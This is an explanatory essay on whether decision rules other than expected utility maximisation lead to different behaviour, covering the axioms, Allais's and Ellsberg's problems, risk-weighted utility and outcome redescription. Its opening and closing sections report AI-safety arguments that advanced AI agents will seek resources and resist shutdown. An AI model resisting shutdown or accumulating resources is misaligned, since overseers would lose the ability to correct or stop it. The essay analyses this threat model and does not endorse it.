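# Can a decision rule that is not expected utility maximisation lead to different behaviour?

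## The question and the concepts it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its actions will bring about. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total. Frank Ramsey proposed a theory of this kind in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about it in 1944. Critics have since proposed many other rules. Under some, the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and under one, it compares options only by their worst possible outcomes.

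A common reply to critics of expected utility maximisation is that other decision rules cannot lead to different behaviour in an agent whose preferences are complete and whose conduct is consistent. On this view, the agent's choices will match those of some expected utility maximiser, whatever rule it thinks it is following. A version of this reply has become part of the debate on the dangers of AI. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes some fifteen years of papers and posts in which writers on AI safety cite theorems to this effect. These writers conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as expected utility maximisers, and often add that such agents will probably seek resources and resist being shut down. Thornley thinks the theorems do not exist in the form they cite.

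### Lotteries and utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. A sure thing counts as a lottery too, with one outcome at probability 1. If a lottery gives outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and u is the agent's utility function, the lottery's expected utility is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who can choose either £100 for certain or a lottery with an 80% chance of nothing and a 20% chance of £1000. The lottery pays £200 on average. Suppose the agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1000. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent takes the £100. For a second agent, whose utility is proportional to money (0, 1 and 10), the lottery's expected utility is 2,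 so this agent takes the lottery. Both agents maximise expected utility, so turning down a gamble with a higher average payoff doesn't by itself show that an agent follows some other rule.

"Utility" has two meanings here that are often confused. In the first, utility numbers only rank sure outcomes, with a higher number for a preferred outcome. Averages of these numbers can't be used to compare lotteries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with two even-chance lotteries. One has outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other has outcomes numbered 0 and 5, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. Relabelling the top outcome 10 instead of 5 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but it raises the second lottery's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

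A utility function that describes choices under risk carries more information than a ranking of the options, and it is usually found from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so a scale where Amsterdam is 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5 fits the same choices.

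Her choices alone don't show whether the figure of 3/4 reflects how much she would like Bangkok or how she feels about gambling. Schwarz finds it strange that economists explain risk aversion by the declining value of extra money, since a person might value every penny equally and still avoid risks. That person could well take the sure £100 in the example above. An observer could then assign her utilities of 0, 1 and 4, although by her own account £1000 is ten times as good as £100.

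### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries and asked which of them can be described as maximising the expected value of a utility function. Their theorem has four axioms.

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Asked to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, the agent has an answer, even if the answer is "equally good". (On one view every choice reveals such a preference, which would make the axiom true automatically.)
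- *Transitivity*: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam.
- *Continuity*: if one outcome is better than a second and the second better than a third, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain, so even death has a place on their scale.
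- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers "heads Bangkok, tails Cardiff" to "heads Amsterdam, tails Cardiff".

The theorem also needs an assumption called Reduction, which Schwarz lists as a fifth axiom and some writers mention only in passing. Under Reduction, the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, an even chance of an even chance of Cardiff is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of Cardiff. The assumption matters more when the two draws happen at different times and the agent can act between them.

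A utility function whose expected value describes the agent's preferences exists if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms. An agent that violates any of them therefore cannot be described as an expected utility maximiser, and completeness alone is not enough to make it one. For example, many people have a definite preference in each of two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, but their two answers together violate independence.

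The claim therefore depends on what "consistent" means. If a consistent agent is by definition one that obeys transitivity, continuity and independence, the claim is true but uninteresting, because the defender has assumed what the critics reject. The interesting version derives independence from a requirement on how an agent behaves as a decision unfolds. The leading attempt at this is Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem about decision trees.

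### Trees, plans and dominated strategies

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision problem in stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the story of Ulysses, who has to sail past the island of the sirens:

- At the first choice point, Ulysses either has his crew tie him to the mast or sails unrestrained.
  - If the crew ties him up, he reaches home, somewhat humiliated.
  - If he sails unrestrained, he comes to a second choice point, where he hears the song.
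    - He can stay on the island for good.
    - He can sail on and reach home with his dignity intact.

A plan, or strategy, specifies what to do at every choice point the agent might reach. Ulysses has three plans: be tied up, sail free and stay, or sail free and go home. Before setting out, he likes the last one best. But he expects that the song would change his mind and he would not carry out that plan, so he has himself tied up.

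Most trees of interest to decision theorists also contain points where the agent has no say. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, distinguishes choice points from chance points, which have known probabilities, and from event points, where something uncertain happens and nobody has supplied the odds. (A roulette wheel is the usual model for the known odds and a horse race for the unknown.)

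With chance points in the tree, every plan amounts to a lottery. Suppose that an agent can take £100 or enter a draw. One entrant in five gets through the draw and may then either accept £400 or toss a fair coin for £1000. The plan "enter, then accept" is a 20% chance of £400, and the plan "enter, then toss" is a 10% chance of £1000. Staying out is £100 for certain. Someone could instead offer the agent a single choice among these three lotteries. One of the main disputes is whether the agent must end up with the same lottery in both cases. The four axioms do not settle this, because they concern preferences and include nothing about stages.

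A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another strategy whose result it prefers. In Schwarz's example, an agent could have kept an item A at no cost but, after some trading, ends up with A minus a penny. Because the comparison uses the agent's own preferences, it appeals to people who do not want to tell others what to value. However, it can be unclear which strategies an agent could have followed. Nothing physically stops Ulysses from sailing past the Sirens untied and going home, but if he is sure to give in to their song, it is hard to say that this plan was ever open to him.

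### Describing, deciding and ought

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility can mean that its choices can be described that way, that it makes them by calculating expected utilities, or that it is choosing as it should. People on both sides of the debate shift between these meanings.

The claim about description is the weakest. It requires only that an observer who knew the agent's choices could write down a utility function whose expected value those choices maximise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem, which means it proves only that preferences or choices that meet certain axioms can be described as maximising a function of a certain form. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes the orthodox view, on which preferences come first and the theorist derives probabilities and utilities from them. The agent need not have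 used these numbers in deciding.

An agent whose behaviour can be modelled as expected utility maximisation need not decide by maximising expected utility. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, stress this about arguments from dominated strategies. Such an argument may show that an agent will follow a dominated strategy unless its behaviour can be modelled with some probabilities and utilities, but the agent can still use any decision procedure that avoids dominated strategies. Clifton and DiGiovanni mention an agent that considers a set of probability distributions, identifies the plans that are permissible given that set, and picks one. This agent can be immune to sure losses, and the single distribution that an observer later fits to its choices may have nothing to do with its beliefs. DiGiovanni raised the point again in August 2026, when Grilo (2026) summarised Hammond's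 theorem in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grilo agreed that the completeness in Hammond's conclusion is a property of the agent's behaviour as an observer represents it.

The claim that an agent ought to maximise expected utility needs the further premise that rationality requires satisfying the axioms. Schwarz considers an argument for this premise, that agents who violate the axioms make patently bad choices in some decision problems with several stages. Thornley points out that writers on AI safety use the same considerations to support the prediction that advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms, whether or not rationality requires it.

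Whether a different rule leads to different behaviour is mainly a descriptive question. An argument that a pattern of choice is irrational or ruinous may give us reason to expect that few agents will show it for long, but it does not make the pattern consistent with expected utility maximisation.

### Which problems are we comparing?

An agent is behaviourally equivalent to an expected utility maximiser if it makes the same choices as some such maximiser in every decision problem of a stated class. The utility function must be the same for the whole class, because almost any agent would qualify if the function could change from one problem to the next.

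A single choice between two different lotteries cannot refute expected utility maximisation, because some utility function always fits the choice. Suppose an agent picks one of the lotteries, for any reason or none. Give each outcome a utility equal to its probability in the chosen lottery minus its probability in the rejected one. The chosen lottery's expected utility then exceeds the other's by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive because the lotteries differ. The choice therefore maximises expected utility under this function, though the function may be absurd (it may rank £100 above £1000).

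Several separate choices are a harder test. Take the very cautious agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome, and offer it £100 for certain against a chance of £1000. It takes the £100, and so far the utilities 0, 1 and 4 describe it perfectly well. With those utilities, though, it ought to switch to the lottery once the chance of £1000 rises above one in four, and it does not. An observer can patch the description by lowering the utility of £1000. At 1.001, the function fits every refusal up to a 99.9% chance of winning. But the agent would refuse at 99.99% too, and at any chance short of certainty, and no utility function that ranks £1000 above £100 at all can keep up with it. The agent is behaviourally equivalent to an expected utility maximiser over a limited list of these offers and not over the full range. (The axiom it breaks is continuity.)

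When choices come in stages, an agent's behaviour depends on how it treats its plans as well as on its preferences. Two agents with the same ranking of lotteries may act differently in the same decision tree, because one carries out its original plan and the other reconsiders at each choice point. Agents with different rankings may also act alike. An agent whose ranking violates expected utility might find that acting on it in trees leads to dominated strategies, and might depart from it often enough to behave much like an expected utility maximiser. The claim that the two kinds of agent behave equivalently is most plausible in such cases.

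Risks that matter in a single choice can average out over a lifetime of choices. Schwarz imagines a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Under many cautious rules, an agent would refuse a single bet. But the chance of failing to come out ahead is about 38% over 10 bets, about 3% over 100, and less than one in a million over 1000. Under many of the same rules, the agent would therefore accept a thousand bets as a package, as would an agent that maximised expected money. An agent that considers only the worst case would still refuse, since it could lose all thousand tosses and £400.

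## Theorems about single choices: where other rules part from expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. People who defend expected utility maximisation usually cite the "if" part. The "only if" part matters more here, because it means that a rule that breaks one of the axioms ranks some lotteries in a way that no expected utility maximiser would.

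The first half has a short proof when the number of outcomes is finite. Suppose Cardiff is the best outcome and Amsterdam the worst. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some lottery between these two, and we take the chance of Cardiff in that lottery as the outcome's utility. Bangkok, in the earlier example, has a utility of 3/4. By independence, we can replace Bangkok with its equivalent lottery wherever it appears without making the result better or worse. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is therefore as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

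For the second half, take any two lotteries p and q, and mix each with a third lottery s, so that the agent gets the original lottery with probability α and s otherwise. If U stands for expected utility, the two mixtures have expected utilities αU(p) + (1 − α)U(s) and αU(q) + (1 − α)U(s). Their difference is α[U(p) − U(q)], which has the same sign as U(p) − U(q). So every expected utility maximiser satisfies independence, whatever its utility function. If a rule breaks independence, a choice between p and q and a choice between their mixtures with s are enough to show it.

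An agent with complete preferences can still depart from expected utility. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, explains that completeness, transitivity and continuity together guarantee only that some function V assigns a number to each lottery, with higher numbers for preferred lotteries. Adding independence makes V a probability-weighted average of utilities and gives the theory most of its empirical content. Most rival theories keep V and relax independence.

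### The risk-weighted rule and Allais's problems

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended one such rival, risk-weighted expected utility. Order a lottery's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best. The lottery's score is then

u(x₁) + r(probability of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(probability of at least x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The agent is certain to get at least the worst outcome, so that outcome's utility counts in full. Each further gain in utility is multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance of happening counts for only a quarter of its utility, so the agent is cautious even if each extra dollar adds the same utility.

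Allais's two problems show the difference. The agent chooses between A and B in the first, and between C and D in the second. The table gives the probabilities, and the scores when the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

| Lottery | $0 | $1M | $5M | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
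| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

B's score starts at 0 for the worst outcome. The chance of at least $1 million is 0.99, so the first gain adds 0.99² = 0.9801. The chance of $5 million is 0.10, so the second gain adds 0.10² = 0.01. The total is 0.9901, just below A's score. The risk-weighted agent therefore takes A in the first problem and D in the second.

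An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities takes B and D, and no other utility function would lead a maximiser to take A and D. We can keep 0 and 1 as the utilities of $0 and $1 million, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and let v be the utility of $5 million. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1. The risk-weighted rule gives A and D for any v between 1.21 and 2.99.

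According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), for this to be possible the weighting function must give a 0.01 difference in probability more weight near certainty than lower down. With r(p) = p², raising the chance of at least $1 million from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.0199 to the score, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.0021.

In many other problems, this agent's choices would not show that it uses an unusual rule. The agent gives a lottery that pays a single prize x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, a score of p²u(x). Taking the square root of every score preserves their order and gives p√u(x), which is an expected utility. For these lotteries, the agent is therefore behaviourally equivalent to an expected utility maximiser whose utilities are the square roots of its own. A, C and D are all lotteries of this kind, but the equivalence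 fails for B, which has two prizes. The square-root utilities of 0, 1 and 1.41 give B an expected utility of about 1.03, so the maximiser takes B where the risk-weighted agent takes A.

For the same reason, this agent never shows Allais's other pattern, the common ratio effect. In Starmer's version, someone prefers $3000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4000 to a 25% chance of $3000. The second pair is the first with all the chances of winning divided by four, so expected utility maximisers must choose the same way in both. An agent with r(p) = p² must do so too. A milder weighting function, r(p) = (p + p²)/2, does produce the effect. If utility is proportional to money, the $3000 option scores 3000 against 2880 in the first pair and about 469 against 480 in the second.

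### Testing a set of choices

Lim and Strzalecki (2026) point out in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that Allais's two choices, on their own, do not directly break any of the axioms. Independence relates a choice between two lotteries to a choice between mixtures of them. Both of Allais's choices are between mixtures, and the agent has not been asked to choose between the underlying lotteries, which are $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the agent prefers the certain million, independence requires it to choose C over D. If it prefers the gamble, independence requires it to choose B over A. The risk-weighted agent prefers the gamble, which it scores at about 1.65, so its choice of A over B breaks independence.

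There is a more direct proof of the conflict, which Border (1984), in *Aspects of normative decision theory*, sets out. Toss a fair coin to decide which of the two problems counts. If the agent picks A and D, it faces an even mixture of those two lotteries:

- $5 million with probability 0.05
- $1 million with probability 0.50
- nothing with probability 0.45

An even mixture of the rejected lotteries, B and C, gives the same probabilities as an even mixture of A and D. So for any utility function, the expected utilities of A and D add up to the same total as those of B and C. That would be impossible if A had a higher expected utility than B and D had a higher one than C.

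A small change to B makes the result look worse for the agent. Raise its chance of $1 million from 0.89 to 0.892 and lower its chance of nothing to 0.008. The risk-weighted agent still prefers A, because the new version of B scores about 0.994. But the mixture of rejected lotteries now gives $1 million with probability 0.501 and nothing with probability 0.449, while the chance of $5 million is the same as before. It is better than the mixture of chosen lotteries on any view that favours more money. The agent agrees: asked to compare the two mixtures as single lotteries, it would take the one made from the options it rejected. (What it does if the coin is really tossed before it chooses depends on how it acts in decision trees.)

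Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, proved that every conflict with expected utility has this form. His condition uses stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of that prize or better, and for some prize a higher chance.

Suppose an agent has picked one lottery from each of several menus. We are looking for a single utility function that increases with money and gives each pick a higher expected utility than anything else on its menu. Without these requirements, a function that gave everything the same utility would fit any choices. Now suppose one of the menus is drawn at random. The agent's picks give one overall lottery, and replacing each pick with a mixture of the lotteries rejected from the same menu gives another. Such a function exists if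 and only if no choice of menu probabilities and mixtures makes the second lottery equal or stochastically dominate the first.

If every chosen lottery has a higher expected utility than every rejected lottery on the same menu, the agent's overall lottery has a higher expected utility than the critic's. The critic then cannot succeed, because a lottery that equals or dominates another cannot have a lower expected utility. The converse follows from a standard theorem about when a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

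If the agent has made only one choice, the critic has only one menu and must build a lottery at least as good as the chosen one by mixing the rejected ones. This is impossible against a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p². Mixing two lotteries averages their chances of reaching each level of utility, and because r is convex (its graph curves upwards), r of an average is never more than the average of r. For example, a 20% chance and an 80% chance of the same prize, with utility 1, score 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. An even mixture gives a 50% chance, which scores only 0.25. In general, a mixture never scores higher than the average of its components' scores, and so never higher than the best of them.

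Suppose the agent has picked its single favourite from a menu, and some mixture of the rejected lotteries equals or dominates it. The mixture would score at least as high as the favourite, because the rule never ranks a dominated lottery higher. But then at least one of the rejected lotteries would score that high too, and the agent would not have a single favourite. So no such mixture exists, and any one choice by this agent, from a menu of any length, maximises expected utility for some increasing utility function. The choice of A over B fits every function with v below 1.1 and the choice of D over C fits every function with v above it, but no function fits both choices.

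The shape of r matters for this result. An agent with r(p) = √p gives extra weight to small chances of doing well, and may prefer a mixture to either of its components. It scores both $1 million for certain and a 25% chance of $5 million at 1, but an even mixture of the two at about 1.14. No expected utility maximiser could have the mixture as its unique favourite from a menu of all three, so if the agent picks the mixture, that single choice is enough to tell them apart.

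Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, the choices fit expected utility with probability 1, whatever the subjects choose and however many choices they make. Each new lottery has prizes that have not appeared before, so an observer can set the utilities of those prizes to fit the new choice. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, which was built in roughly this way, they found no subject whose choices conflicted with expected utility. When they also required more money to have more utility, a conflict was possible for 2,035 of the 4,741 subjects, and 414 of those subjects made choices that conflicted with this stricter version.

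They also simulated an agent that follows a version of prospect theory, a rule that distorts probabilities, and gave it 749,700 pairs of choices. With three sets of parameters from earlier research, they found 834, 521 and 293 pairs that no increasing utility function could fit. Even when they chose parameters to make conflicts common, the highest count was 2,702, about one pair in 280. These proportions depend on the lotteries in the simulation. Still, an agent can always follow a different rule and rarely face two choices that together reveal this.

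### Other rules and the axioms they relax

Rank-dependent utility has the same formula as Buchak's rule. The economist John Quiggin proposed a first version in 1982. Rank-dependent utility keeps a weakened form of independence. If two lotteries give the same chance of reaching some level of utility, that level adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In Menahem Yaari's version, the simplest, utility is proportional to money and the weighting function accounts for all of the agent's caution. This describes the person in Schwarz's example who values every penny equally and still turns down a 20% chance of £1000 for a sure £100. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only £40 to that person. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's cumulative prospect theory adds a reference point and weights the probabilities of gains and losses separately.

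Betweenness preferences relax independence in another way. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it must be indifferent between them and any mixture of the two, but it need not satisfy the rest of the axiom. Weighted utility is an example. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight that depends on the outcome, rescales the results to add up to 1, and uses them as the probabilities when averaging utility. If the utilities are again 0, 1 and 2, and the agent gives getting nothing eleven times the weight of the other outcomes, then B scores 1.09/1.10, or about 0.99, against 1 for A, and D scores 0.02 against about 0.011 for C. The agent therefore chooses A and D, as the risk-weighted agent does.

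The two agents behave differently in other choices. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and about a 71% chance of $5 million, since both score 1. It scores a coin toss between the two at only about 0.85, so it would pay to avoid the toss, whereas an agent with betweenness preferences and the same indifference would not.

A few rules keep more of independence but give up another requirement, such as transitivity. Under regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed, the agent compares what it gets from an option with what the alternative would have paid in the same circumstances. For example, three tickets might each pay a small, a medium or a large prize depending on which of three equally likely events occurs, with the prizes arranged differently on each ticket. An agent that especially dislikes large regrets can prefer the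 first ticket to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, although all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Most people who claim that consistent agents maximise expected utility would not call this agent consistent.

Maxmin expected utility applies when the agent does not know the probabilities. The agent considers a set of possible probability distributions, works out each option's expected utility under every one of them, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, from 1961, is the standard case. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent draws one ball and has two choices to make:

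- $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black
- $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow

Ellsberg reported that most people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. No single probability distribution fits both answers. The first requires red to be more probable than black, but the second requires "black or yellow" to be more probable than "red or yellow", which means black must be more probable than red.

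A maxmin agent that considers every possible number of black balls gives both of these answers. The chance of red is 1/3, while the chance of black could be as low as 0. The chance of black or yellow is 2/3, while the chance of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3. The agent breaks the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for unknown probabilities, which requires a comparison of two options to ignore the events in which they pay the same. Both options in the second choice pay $100 on yellow. When the probabilities are known, the set contains only one distribution and the rule is expected utility maximisation, so this agent would never choose both A and D in Allais's problems.

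A single choice can distinguish the maxmin agent from an expected utility maximiser that knows the chance of red is 1/3. Suppose each agent bets on one colour, and a winning bet pays $100 for red and $101 for black or yellow. Black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, so one of them must be at least as probable as red. The maximiser therefore bets on black or yellow, whereas the maxmin agent still bets on red.

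### Describing people and advising them

The inventors of most of these rules wanted to describe how people choose, so by this standard a rule fails if people do not behave as it predicts. Starmer counted well over ten such theories by 2000, and set aside whether the behaviour they describe is rational. Almost all of the theories keep transitivity and assume that people never choose a stochastically dominated lottery. *Ever since Allais* (2021) tested these assumptions together with independence. For most subjects, the departures from independence were small compared with the departures from the assumptions that the rival theories share with expected utility. Many people may therefore follow none of these rules closely.

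Whether such a rule is rational is a separate question from whether it changes behaviour. Buchak argues that a rational agent may decide how much weight to give unlikely gains, and that the axioms of expected utility theory wrongly forbid this. Allais took a similar view of his own examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that consistency requires an agent to have complete and transitive preferences and to respect stochastic dominance, and that nothing supports the theory's stronger demands. He proposed to determine what else rationality requires by observing the choices of people we have independent reasons to think rational.

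Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms extended the theory to unknown probabilities, disagreed. His own choices had violated the theory when Allais questioned him in Paris in 1952. On reflection, he decided that this was a mistake, comparable to holding inconsistent beliefs, so he changed his preferences and kept his axioms.

A representation theorem alone cannot show that we should maximise expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) examine the argument that we should, because our preferences should satisfy certain axioms and anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. They object that someone can be represented as a maximiser without being one.

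They imagine a man called Jones who pours a fine whisky down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. Jones still satisfies the axioms if all his preferences match those of some possible puritan who maximises expected utility, but he has not maximised expected utility as measured by his own desires.

The argument needs the further premise that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the agent's actual degrees of belief and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reject this premise both as a claim about psychology and as a definition. The psychological claim has no evidence, because people do not satisfy the axioms and nobody has studied creatures that do. If we instead define belief and desire as whatever the theorem assigns, anyone who satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility by definition, so the advice to maximise it has no content for them.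 Anyone who does not satisfy the axioms has no beliefs or desires in this sense, so the advice does not apply to them.

A more modest conclusion is that we should act as if we maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem then adds no support, because acting this way is the same as satisfying the axioms, which the argument already assumed we should do. Someone who doubts independence will therefore doubt the premise as much as the conclusion. The theorem remains true, but their objection means that a defender of independence has to argue for the axiom itself.

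The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* argues against the axiom, comparing it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from the other postulates before they found that consistent geometries could do without it. On this view, choosing A and D in Allais's problems is reasonable because the first problem offers a guaranteed million, which the agent gives up by taking B, while the second offers no such guarantee. The post also mentions what it would be like to end up with nothing while knowing that one could have had a million for certain. A defender of expected utility can accept that this matters and reply that ending up with nothing is then a worse outcome after B than after D, so the table misdescribes the outcomes.

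## Redescribing the outcomes: equivalence by changing what is counted

If winning nothing is worse for someone who has given up a sure million, Allais's two problems contain four outcomes instead of three, and we have to apply independence to all four. An agent that chooses A and D then does not necessarily violate independence.

We can call the fourth outcome "disappointing nothing" and give it a utility of −10, while plain nothing, $1 million and $5 million keep their utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Disappointing nothing occurs only in B, with a probability of 1%, so B's expected utility falls from 1.09 to 0.99, just below A's expected utility of 1. The second problem is unchanged, with expected utilities of 0.11 for C and 0.20 for D. An agent with these utilities chooses A and D, maximising expected utility both times.

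With these utilities for money, the utility of disappointing nothing has to be below −9, so the disappointment must hurt more than nine times as much as a million dollars would help. The disappointment can be weaker if the extra $4 million matters less to the agent. If $5 million has a utility of 1.2, any utility below −1 for disappointing nothing is enough.

A redescription this specific has consequences for other choices. Suppose the alternative to B is a 52% chance of $5 million, which is worth 1.04. If winning nothing is worse only for people who gave up a sure million, B is worth 1.09 again, because the agent gave up no sure million, and the agent takes B. If winning nothing is worse whenever the chance of it was only 1%, B is still worth 0.99 and the agent takes the other lottery. An experimenter could therefore find out which description fits, or that neither does.

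### Making room for every preference

Richard Pettigrew argued in 2015 that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory permits if the outcomes are redescribed. Some redescription must work, because we can attach the name of the lottery to each of its outcomes, so that "$1 million from A" and "$1 million from B" count as different things. We can then shift the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, all by the same amount, until its expected utility equals its risk-weighted score. With r(p) = p², B has a risk-weighted score of 0.9901 and an expected utility of 1.09, so we subtract 0.0999 from the utility of each of B's outcomes. We subtract 0.18 from the utility of each of D's outcomes and leave A's unchanged. The agent now maximises expected utility over the relabelled outcomes in every choice it makes.

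Buchak resists this treatment. On her view, someone who avoids B need not think that winning nothing is any worse after B than after D. The person cares about features of the whole lottery, including how bad the worst outcome is and how likely the better ones are.

The relabelling is also too general, because it requires only that a rule give each lottery a score. It works equally well for a perverse rule that prefers small chances of winning to large ones. And the new utilities cannot be measured independently. We found Bangkok's utility of 3/4 by offering a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over two other cities, but nobody can offer "nothing, as won in lottery B" as a prize in another lottery. An observer has to calculate the risk-weighted scores first and derive the utilities from them, so someone must apply Buchak's rule before the relabelled theory can predict anything about a lottery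 the agent has not yet faced.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Writers on AI safety have had a similar argument about a more sweeping redescription. It began with claims like those Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky argues that an agent we cannot view as having consistent utilities must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to look to us, at least approximately, like an expected utility maximiser.

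Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that expected utility maximisation by itself is compatible with any behaviour. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which an agent does exactly what it actually does over its whole existence, and 0 to every other history, the agent maximises expected utility whatever it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches. Shah concluded that being describable as a utility maximiser does not make a system goal-directed, and so does not make it dangerous in the way people fear. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and having goals.

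In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the agent may like histories in which it travels in a circle, and no series of choices could show that it is incoherent. The agent has paid $150 to get back to where it was only if outcomes are states of the world at a moment.

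Yudkowsky evidently has states in mind, since he treats a circular trip of this kind as a mistake. Ngo replies that no theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and that many sensible goals concern histories. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single snapshot of the world with enough information to show whether that happened. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because it is older and remembers the journey. An observer who counts such differences can excuse the circular trip, just as an observer can fit any choices between Lim and Strzalecki's lotteries, whose prizes never repeat.

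People ignore these differences in everyday life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though accepting the second offer, unlike the first, also leaves them with a memory of having refused. Ngo argues that the axioms don't require us to ignore that memory. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, but that he stood by the post's broad argument.

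### What a theorem holds fixed

Defenders of coherence arguments replied, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay and elsewhere, that the objection misreads the theorems. Such a theorem starts with a particular system and a particular account of what it is trying to get, and concerns whether some utility function fits that account. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* says the question is whether a system is a utility maximiser "over some specific stuff", not over anything at all. Its theorem concerns utility over final states, and is nontrivial mainly when the agent acts early to influence a much later state.

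In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and cares only about the number of lives he saves. A liver transplant for a boy called Johnny costs $1 million and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could have saved two more people and $900,000 by doing the reverse. Setting aside options too large for his budget, either his decisions fit a single price per life or he could have saved more lives with the same money. This conclusion can be false of a real administrator, because "lives saved" was fixed before anyone looked at his decisions.

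Yudkowsky then lets Robert value some lives more than others. If a child counts for more than a pensioner, we can criticise him only when he could have saved more people of one age without saving fewer of another. If he also values girls and boys differently, the criticism weakens further. In the limit, where each patient is a separate category, Robert can defend paying for the transplant by saying that he wanted to save Johnny, and we can fault him only if he could have saved everyone he did save and someone else as well. The histories in Shah's objection divide outcomes even more finely.

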